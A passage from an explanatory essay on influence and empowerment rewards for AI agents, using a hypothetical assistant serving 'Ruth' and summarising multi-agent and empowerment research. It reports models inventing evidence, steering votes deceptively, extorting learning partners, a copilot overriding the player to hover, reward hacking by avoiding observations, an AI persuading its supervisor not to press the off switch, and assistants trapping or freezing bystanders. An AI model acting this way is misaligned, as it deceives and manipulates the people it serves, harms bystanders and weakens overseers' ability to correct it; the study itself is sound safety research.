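where $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates assign to the real imposter, and $t'$ is the last time the game asked. Crewmates also practised identifying the imposter from what they had seen and heard. The combined training doubled their win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, although the speaking reward contributed relatively little of the gain.

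The trained crewmates often accused the right player, but they sometimes made up the evidence. Their reward depended on whether the others reached the true conclusion, not on how they reached it, so an invented sighting could earn as much as a real one. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game. If Ruth's assistant were rewarded only for leading her to correct beliefs about her pension, it too could earn that reward by inventing evidence.

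The researchers also found degenerate solutions. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking, so that only the imposter spoke and everyone voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way until the imposter could adapt. The researchers prevented this silence by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed. For the imposters, they reversed the sign of the speaking reward, and the imposters learned to imitate how the crewmates talked and to accuse innocent players.

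Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to misdirect a vote. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The model playing the Minion picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. Training raised the werewolf team's win rate by 48% for DeepSeek-7B but by only 4.1% for Qwen3-4B. These are small models and the game calls for deception, so the result is evidence of what models can learn from a reward for steering votes, but not of how they behave unprompted.

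Sincere persuaders can do harm too. In a separate experiment without training, Zhang and colleagues gave models on the honest side of Werewolf different instructions. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with no special instructions and 12% when told to plan how to influence the others. When it also had to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, it won 34%. Planning influence alone helped the other four models, so Qwen3-4B's drop isn't a general rule. But it shows how a group can lose when an agent becomes more persuasive without becoming better informed.

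### Shaping how others learn

The agents in these experiments influenced what others did next, but an agent can also influence what others learn. Research on this, known as opponent shaping, usually doesn't reward the agent for influence itself, so the agent changes others only when that improves its own score.

An ordinary learner treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, in which an agent anticipates the other's next learning step. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two agents' adjustable numbers and $V^1$ is the first agent's expected return, a LOLA agent maximises

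$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$$

where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change that the other agent is about to make. That change depends on how the LOLA agent behaves, so it can choose behaviour that teaches the other to be more useful.

They tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored −1.99 each, while two LOLA agents mostly cooperated and scored −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. The ordinary learner scored lower than the LOLA agent but higher than it would have against another ordinary learner.

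Later methods exploit their partners more. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for this game that let one player fix a linear relationship between the two scores, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortionate player can hold the scores to

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score, $s_Y$ is the victim's, $P$ is the score for mutual defection and $\chi$ is greater than 1. With the payoffs above and $\chi = 3$, a victim who always cooperates gets about −1.57 and the extortioner about −0.71. The extortioner achieves this by cooperating in five rounds out of seven. Refusing to cooperate would leave the victim at −2, so giving in is its best response even though most of the gain goes to the other side.

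Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent over many games in which its partner kept learning. Against ordinary learners, it discovered extortion of this kind without seeing how they learned. This surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the agent first led its partner to cooperate consistently, then alternated between extortion and outright defection.

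Extortion also works on people. In laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs did better than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the score for mutual cooperation.

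Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, play the shaper and the partner. The partner updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games, so it could learn from how its partner had changed. The table gives average points per round, on a different scale from the earlier payoffs.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
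| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting, so it was worse off than the victim of ordinary extortion, who gains by giving in. The shaper kept cooperating long enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting together, the same method helped them both. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, it taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The players could only choose between two moves, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a shaper could do in conversation.

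An agent is harder to exploit when it can influence its partner in return. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adapt to their opponent within a single game. Because these agents adapted, a new agent could learn to extort them. But when two extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Ruth can push back against her assistant by threatening to return it to the shop, but she can learn only from her own experience, whereas the company could train the assistant on thousands of households.

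### Paying others to change

An agent can also influence others by rewarding them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents add to one another's rewards. Each agent learned which rewards changed the others' behaviour in ways that raised its own task reward, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

In the Escape Room game, one of two agents has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never managed this. The paying agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because the one leaving paid the other to pull the lever. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner.

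Both agents in these games could pay each other. When Yang and colleagues instead paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Their combined score was near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. The partner loses 1 point per round by cooperating with a defector, so a payment slightly above 1 makes cooperating worthwhile. If we count the payment as a transfer, the partner ends up with about −2, hardly better than if both had defected, while the payer ends up with about −1 and keeps almost all the gain.

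Paying people is often gentler than forcing them, because they can turn down an offer. These agents couldn't refuse payment, because it went directly into the number they learned from. That made it more like the electrodes that doctors implanted in patients' brains than like wages. An assistant that could do the same to Ruth could give her a burst of pleasure whenever she did what it wanted. Yang and colleagues suggest that more intelligent agents might refuse some payments, but leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

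## Rewards for others' power to choose

The guide and the guard at the fork earned the same influence reward, although one gave advice and the other used force. A reward for the walker's own power to choose would distinguish between them, because the walker can still take either path after hearing the guide's advice, but only one path while the guard is holding their arm. An assistant with this kind of reward would lose reward if it locked Ruth's door, or if it drugged her tea and left her too drowsy to do much.

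### Counting the futures a person can bring about

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions starting from state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state of the world afterwards. $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is unpredictability, as in the influence reward, but measured in bits. Variation in the outcome that is due to luck or to somebody else doesn't count. The maximum is taken over every way the person could pick actions. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, the most information that a line can carry. In this case the person's actions are the input to the line, and the later state of the world is the output.

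If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A walker free to go either way at the fork has 1 bit of empowerment, while a walker in the guard's grip has none. Someone who can reach any of 16 states has 4 bits. If a coin toss sends the walker left or right whatever the walker does, both outcomes are still possible, but the walker's empowerment is zero.

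Empowerment is hard to calculate, and a helper needs a simulator of the world to do it. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching, so they used three simpler measures of what they call choice:

$$DC = \lvert \text{range}(S_{t+n} \mid s_t) \rvert, \qquad EC = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t), \qquad IC = H\big(\pi(a \mid s_t)\big)$$

Discrete choice, $DC$, is the number of states the person might be in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice, $EC$, is how unpredictable that later state is. Immediate choice, $IC$, is how unpredictable the person's next action is. All three depend on the person's usual behaviour, $\pi$, whereas empowerment depends on everything the person could do.

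This difference matters for someone with settled tastes. Suppose Ruth could spend Sunday afternoon at home, in the park, at the shops or at her sister's. If she is equally likely to choose each, her entropic choice is 2 bits. If she goes to her sister's 85% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time, it is about 0.85 bits, although nobody is stopping her from going to the park. An assistant rewarded for entropic choice could gain by starting a quarrel between the sisters, because Ruth would then have no favourite place to spend her Sundays.

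### Why not just guess what people want?

A helper that guesses someone's goal can guess wrong, but having more options is useful for most goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues draw on a theorem by Alex Turner and others. Roughly, if one action leads to a larger set of futures that includes a copy of the set another action leads to, the first action is the better choice under most reward functions. The theorem does not guarantee that more options will serve a particular person's goals.

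Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small grid world. Four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, who walked straight towards a goal whenever the way was clear. The helper could move the blocks but could not see the goal. The table gives results from 100 trials, with step counts for the successful trials only.

| Helper | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
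| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Considers every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When the goal-guessing helper failed, it had usually put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment helper would have moved the block because that gave the person another place to go. But the empowerment helper was slower, and its approach was unnecessary when a helper had a short, accurate list of goals.

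Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace Asimov's three laws of robotics, which led the robot Herbie to lie. Du and colleagues summarise the proposal as combining the human's empowerment, the robot's own, and the human's power over the robot. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Cannell reasons that a selfish AI would have to estimate its own future power well to be dangerous, so an altruistic AI could use the same method to estimate other people's. On this view, any technical obstacle to building the altruistic AI would also hinder the selfish one.

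Cannell also answers the usual worry about proxies by arguing that people first need health, money, knowledge and allies, whatever they want in the long run. The best plans for different goals therefore become more alike as an agent plans further ahead, and empowerment estimates the plan they have in common.

### Options that nobody wants or knows about

Empowerment depends on how many states Ruth can bring about, regardless of how much she would like any of them. Giving her a panel of 20 light switches would add 20 bits, because she could set it in $2^{20}$ ways. If restoring her pension let her spend the month in a thousand different ways, that would add only about 10 bits, so the assistant would get a higher reward by buying the panel.

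Cannell discusses a related trick. The original formula measured an agent's effect on its own later sensory input, so an agent could score highly by standing in front of a mirror or using a command that echoed whatever it typed. Cannell proposes measuring effects on the state of the world instead. This solves the mirror problem but not the problem with the switches, because they do change the state of the world.

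The exact formula also counts actions that people have no way of discovering. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat us as already having that money. Similarly, if the assistant hides the letter from the pension office, Ruth could still phone and say the words that would restore her pension. Her calculated empowerment stays the same, even though she now has no reason to call. Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach, given what it can compute.

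There is some evidence that useless options can inflate a practical measure of empowerment. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimated how much control language models had while browsing websites and using software tools, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. The estimates mostly rose with success at the tasks. But a Qwen model that did badly on a copy of the Reddit website had an estimate about as high as some better models, because in 40% of its runs it went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, smaller models had higher estimates because they kept making up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

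These models weren't gaming anything, because nobody had rewarded them for empowerment. But an agent rewarded for Ruth's score might learn to give her the same kind of empty variety. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage gaming, and note that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

### The copilot that would not land

In the video game Lunar Lander, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Most people find it extremely difficult. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that could change the player's commands. The copilot couldn't see the flags, so it relied on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands. One version earned reward only for landings, and the other also earned a bonus for the player's control.

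Empowerment took too long to compute during live play, so the bonus instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied across 10 simulated random sequences of commands.

Twenty people played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it, which is good evidence that the bonus helped, at least in this game. The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the craft was steadier and that they had less control over the side thrusters, so the copilot improved their chances partly by taking over some of the controls.

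These results come from a bonus with a weight of 0.001, which had worked best in simulations. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering keeps the bonus high because the craft can go almost anywhere while it is in the air and nowhere once it lands.

A worked example with invented numbers shows where landing stops being worthwhile. Suppose the player has 4 bits of empowerment at every step in the air and none after landing, a landing earns 100, and the discount factor is 0.99. If $c$ is the weight on empowerment, hovering forever earns

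$$4c\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4c}{1 - 0.99} = 400c$$

Landing at once earns 100, so hovering wins when $c$ is greater than 0.25. (This isn't comparable with the 0.001 in the experiment, which multiplied a variance instead of bits.)

Waiting one step earns $4c$ but loses 1, because the discounted value of the landing falls from 100 to 99. If waiting is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile again at the next step. The ideal copilot therefore lands immediately when the weight $c$ is 0.24 but never lands when it is 0.26, so tests with gradually increasing weights might give no warning. If the copilot looks further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.025.

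Cannell replies that the trouble lies in the settings and in the shortness of the game. A real pilot would run out of fuel and die, or land and live for years, so an AI concerned with the pilot's long-term empowerment would land the craft. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the pilot has $E_{\text{air}}$ bits per step in flight and $E_{\text{ground}}$ after landing, and a landing earns $R$, hovering wins only when

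$$c\,(E_{\text{air}} - E_{\text{ground}}) > R\,(1-\gamma)$$

If life on the ground offers at least as many options as flight, the copilot lands whatever the weight. But if flight offers enough extra options, the copilot would circle until fuel ran too low to safely wait any longer, however much the pilot wanted to land.

### The helper in the corridor

In experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the helper learned to stand on the switch and hold the door open for the leader, provided that it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choice. In another grid world, the door was always open and the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. The researchers found that the helper could become an obstacle instead, because an open area offers the leader more moves than a corridor.

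In an open square, the leader could move in four directions or stay put, but at the end of the corridor it could only stay put or turn back. When the helper considered the leader's choices over a short horizon but had a high discount factor, it moved into the corridor entrance and stayed there. This kept the leader in the open, where it had more moves available but couldn't reach the apple.

Combining the high discount factor with a longer horizon fixed the problem: the helper both opened the door and left the corridor clear. The horizon was 12 steps, which was effectively unlimited in such a small grid. The leader had time to enter the corridor and come out again, so the corridor probably counted as extra places to go instead of as a trap. Franzmeyer and colleagues also suggest constrained optimisation, but don't test it.

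Franzmeyer and colleagues tried Du and colleagues' earlier method in the same two worlds, with horizons from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both worlds. The default horizon of 10 failed in both. They suspect that the earlier method mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. However, they were testing a rival to their own method and changed only its horizon, so better tuning might have improved its results.

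Their own method did well in more complicated games. In one, two agents could pick an apple only by standing on different sides of it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice was about as useful there as one rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice changes at every step, whereas the shared reward mostly arrived only when a pursuer caught the leader.

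The longer horizon solves the corridor problem because the leader can walk out again. If a door locked behind the leader, looking further ahead would not help and would only add to the number of lost options.

### Counting what people actually do

A later method avoids giving people credit for actions they would never take. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment as

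$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a^H_t$ is what the human does at step $t$ and $s^+$ is the state at some randomly chosen later time. It measures how much the human's actual behaviour tells us about the future, beyond what the current state already tells us.

They also prove the first formal link between this kind of reward and what people want. If $J$ is the human's average reward across many possible goals, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the human picks better actions, then for a long enough horizon

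$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, and the guarantee does not cover any single goal, so a pilot who wants to land could do badly while the average stayed high.

In the cooking game Overcooked, a helper trained this way worked with a computer-controlled cook. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the helper moved at random and 5 when it was trained with Du and colleagues' method. The helper trained this way also came first in two other kitchens.

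Myers and colleagues warn that an agent able to restrict its own observations might use this to hack the reward. They don't test this or explain how it would work, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose it rains on half of all days, the forecast is always right, and Ruth takes an umbrella exactly when rain is forecast. If the assistant reads the forecast, her umbrella adds no information about the weather, so the formula gives her 0 bits of control over the rain. If the assistant avoids the forecast, her umbrella predicts the weather perfectly, so the assistant's estimate of her control rises to 1 bit.

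### Training language models to leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code as someone programs. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The aim was an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

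The method starts with finished programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the next few words or symbols are, given the text so far. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimate and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above about 80%. If the next three symbols each have a probability of 95% and the fourth has 40%, the assistant writes three symbols (86% together) and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

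Predictability limits empowerment because the more predictable a person's next action is, the less information it can convey. When text is predictable, the programmer has little influence over the result by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it.

In simulations with another language model, Gemma 3, as the programmer, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative training method. This comparison slightly favors the assistant because Gemma 3 had also written the programs used for training. The assistant still achieved the highest share of problems solved when a different model played the programmer.

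Eighteen people then tried it against an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The result is encouraging but weak evidence that empowerment is safe to maximise. The assistant learned to copy a fixed set of texts and was never rewarded for changing a programmer's situation, so it had no opportunity to discover the equivalent of hovering. Ellis and colleagues also tested it only on short competition problems.

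They suggest that future agents could work out when a person would predictably take some action and take it for them. That would suit Ruth if the action were filling in her address on a form, but the assistant could just as easily predict that she will ring her sister every Sunday. An action can be predictable because it matters little to the person or because they care about it a great deal.

### People who want to give up options

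People sometimes want fewer options. A reader commenting on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest. Both deliberately give up most of their options for a while. The reader thought the hovering copilot illustrated the same problem, because landing also means giving up options. Myers and colleagues raise a similar worry using the example of having children, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday.

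Cannell replies that most such examples exchange one kind of power for another. The tourists spend money and come home with knowledge and a good story, which may strengthen their friendships. Cannell accepts that there are exceptions, such as someone who buys an expensive meal and eats it alone, gaining pleasure but losing money. For these cases, Cannell would model people's short-term wants separately and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title says "almost".

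This concession weakens Cannell's case more than it seems to. Neither the protester at the tree nor people who have children are after short-term pleasure. They are pursuing long-term goals that narrow their futures, and Cannell leaves long-term goals to empowerment. Many people would want children even without the help and company that children can give their parents later.

Another commenter, citing Charlie Steiner, objected that an AI seeking to empower people would want them to build up money and other resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long view favours saving, and suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's. But a discount rate only sets how soon options must exist to count. An assistant rewarded only for Ruth's options gets no reward for her using them, whatever the discount rate.

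The argument that different goals share the same early plans has a similar limit. Cannell points out that an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself, as a selfish one would, so people might be unable to tell them apart until late. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants Ruth to have options would behave much like one that wants her to have a good life, until she decides to spend her savings, which would leave her with fewer options.

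The hardest case came from a commenter called JenniferRM, who asked what such an AI would do about someone who decided to end their life after 500 full and varied years. Cannell answers that a machine rewarded only for that person's empowerment would always oppose the decision, and that any well-designed AI would prevent suicide anyway. If a chance brain injury made a contented man suicidal, his earlier self would want the AI to step in. That is a strong argument about the injured man, but it doesn't obviously apply to someone with no injury who has had five centuries to think. An empowerment reward would count against both deaths because the dead have no options, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

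### Whose wants are they?

The assistant can also change the person. One commenter asked Cannell to compare an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone with one that spends it brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power. From Tuesday on, both people can do more than before, and it isn't clear how the formula would favour the AI that earned money. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create the wealth itself. But Cannell also writes in the essay that "using some clever words to influence humans" towards greater future empowerment would be an easy gain. For example, Ruth's assistant might talk her out of visiting her sister because the time would be better spent on an accounting course.

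Byrnes thinks this difficulty goes deeper than any one formula. In the 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of empowerment relies on a mistaken picture of the mind, in which each person has a free will that causes actions but has no causes itself. In this picture, people are empowered when their free will gets what it wants. They are manipulated when the causes of their action trace back to somebody else's free will. In reality, people's deepest wants also have causes, including their biology, their circumstances and what others have told them.

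On this account, there may be no exact line between manipulating someone and advising them well. Even learning a fact can change what a person wants, and people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes expects the line to blur further for a highly capable AI, because the better it can predict how people will respond to what it says, the less their choices will look like a starting point it ought to leave alone.

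This matters for proposals that depend on people staying in charge. Potham and Harms (2025) want AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such a system shouldn't disable its off switch. But as Byrnes notes, it could stay on by persuading its supervisor not to want to press the switch. To rule that out, its designers would have to specify which kinds of persuasion to forbid. Harms has acknowledged having no formal way to do this, and has suggested penalising the AI for any change it makes to people's values. Byrnes objects that this would discourage it from telling them useful truths.

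Channel capacity avoids the confusion that Byrnes describes because it needs no theory of free will. It treats a person's actions as inputs and measures how much those actions could change. But it leaves out what the person wants, and therefore how they came to want it. If the assistant persuades Ruth that her pension never mattered, she can still reach all the states she could reach before, so her empowerment doesn't fall.

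Byrnes's conclusion may be too pessimistic. Many philosophers think that a choice can be a person's own even though it has causes, for instance if it responds to good reasons. A commenter on the essay argued that any general intelligence would have to divide problems into parts, and would need to stop the process working on one part from hijacking the others. That might give it a natural concept of non-manipulation. Byrnes doubts that human minds contain such separate processes, and thinks that a person working on one part of a problem normally keeps the larger goal in mind.

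Byrnes also considers the obvious counterexample that people help one another despite using the muddled concept. But people who become good at changing what others want mostly keep doing it, and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership.

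## People the reward leaves out

In most of the examples so far, the assistant has harmed Ruth, but it can also help her in ways that harm other people. Suppose the pension office has eight appointments left this week, and Ruth and her neighbour Omar each need one. If the assistant reserves four in Ruth's name, she and Omar each have four to choose from, or 2 bits of empowerment. If it reserves all eight, Ruth has 3 bits and Omar has none. An assistant rewarded for Ruth's empowerment therefore reserves all eight.

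The assistant hasn't deceived or drugged anyone, and it has counted Ruth's options correctly. Omar is a bystander, someone the agent affects but whose good isn't part of its reward. Rewards for happiness also leave out bystanders. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that someone too keen to make one person feel better may do it by harming another, and takes this to be the main truth in Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016).

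### How often helping one person disempowers another

The developers of Disempower-Grid, a suite of small simulated worlds, set out to measure this kind of harm. They add up a bystander's empowerment over a whole run, discounting later steps, and call the expected total $J_B$. An assistant with policy $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if the total is lower than it would be with some reference assistant:

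$$J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some moves raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Suppose the assistant makes $\eta$ more of these moves than the reference assistant does (again discounting later ones), and everything else it does differently helps the bystander by at most $\varepsilon$. Then the bystander loses at least $\eta\delta - \varepsilon$. For example, if $\eta = 5$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the loss is at least 0.5. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover everything else that might happen. But it makes the harm depend on how often the assistant takes harmful opportunities, not just on whether they exist.

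In the experiments, a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goal on a 5 by 5 grid, with walls and movable boxes in random places. One version of the assistant learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the user's empowerment. The other, which the developers call goal inference, learns the same way but tries to get the user to their goal. Neither is rewarded for the bystander's empowerment, which the developers measure only after training. They estimate an agent's empowerment by how much its next move reveals about where it will be three steps later.

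They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained both versions on the same layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
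| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The small differences between the two objectives in the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the bottom two could not. The developers think the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because a moving bystander gets in the way of the user's progress. They suggest that the empowerment assistant has less reason to do this because its calculation of the user's future options assumes that the bystander moves at random, and so already allows for the disturbance. This explanation fits the numbers but is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the empowerment assistant's safer behaviour comes more from a modelling shortcut than from any weight its objective gives to bystanders.

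The reference assistant moves boxes and freezes people at random, and in the last row it sometimes freezes the bystander too. In the 73% of layouts outside the 27%, the trained assistant therefore did no worse than this random one, but the bystander may still have been less free than with no assistant at all.

To see how the harm arose, the developers watched runs from the layouts where it was greatest. When maximising empowerment, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. It didn't do this under goal inference. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though this varied between training runs.

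An assistant without a body harmed the bystander by doing nothing. The bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. When the assistant had the power to freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

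An obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The developers tried this in 110 further layouts, where each agent needed a key to use its goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. With it, users reached their goals less often and bystanders more often.

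The sum works well for the pension appointments. Reserving four gives a total of 4 bits and reserving all eight gives only 3, so the assistant leaves half for Omar. But a sum can still justify taking everything from one person if another gains slightly more than that person loses. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is hard for one neighbour and harder for a whole street.

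### A measure of everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose rewarding an AI system for the power of everyone it affects, with extra weight on those who have least. They start from goals instead of from channel capacity. For each goal $g$ that person $h$ might have, the system estimates $V_h(g)$, the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, given their habits, their mistakes, what they know and what others do. It never guesses which goal the person really has. Individual power is then

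$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. They suggest $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

This deals with one way of gaming the older measure. If the assistant hides the letter from the pension office, Ruth becomes less likely to get her pension back even if she wants it, so her measured power falls. The system also has an incentive not to give her too many options. If people choose worse as the number of options grows, the best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick what they want. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about 19.

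The problem with the panel of light switches mostly remains, though. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula from a list of requirements, one of which is that power over independent parts of life should add up. Suppose Ruth can get each switch into the position she wants 95% of the time. One switch is worth $\log_2(2 \times 0.95^2)$, or about 0.85 bits, and 20 are worth about 17 bits, provided the designers count every combination of switch positions as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure when some goals come in many more variations than others.

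Inequality enters when the system combines people. In the 2026 version, the power of the whole group at one moment is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the least powerful. The table compares this with a plain sum when Ruth and Omar have 6 bits between them and $\xi = 1$.

| Ruth's power | Omar's power | Sum | $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
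| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.02 |

The sum of Ruth's and Omar's power is the same however the assistant divides it, but $P$ is highest when they have equal power. The 2025 paper uses $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Ruth and Omar have 1 bit each, the terms in the formula add up to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Taking away Omar's bit raises his term to 1, and Ruth's term stays above 0 however much power she gains, so the total stays above 1.

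Heitzig and Potham later worked out that this protection holds when at most $2^{\xi}-1$ others gain, which for $\xi = 1$ means a single person. Suppose Ruth, her sister and Omar each have 1 bit, so the terms add up to 1.5. If the assistant takes Omar's last bit and raises the two sisters to 3 bits each, the total falls to $1 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1.25$, and $P$ goes up. Protecting Omar's last choice against any gain to a thousand neighbours would take a $\xi$ of about 10, so the designers have to decide in advance how many beneficiaries to allow for.

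To get from a moment to the long run, the system adds up scores over time in a way that penalises periods when people have little power. It then maximises the result only softly, choosing action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \big(-Q(a)\big)^{-\beta_r}$$

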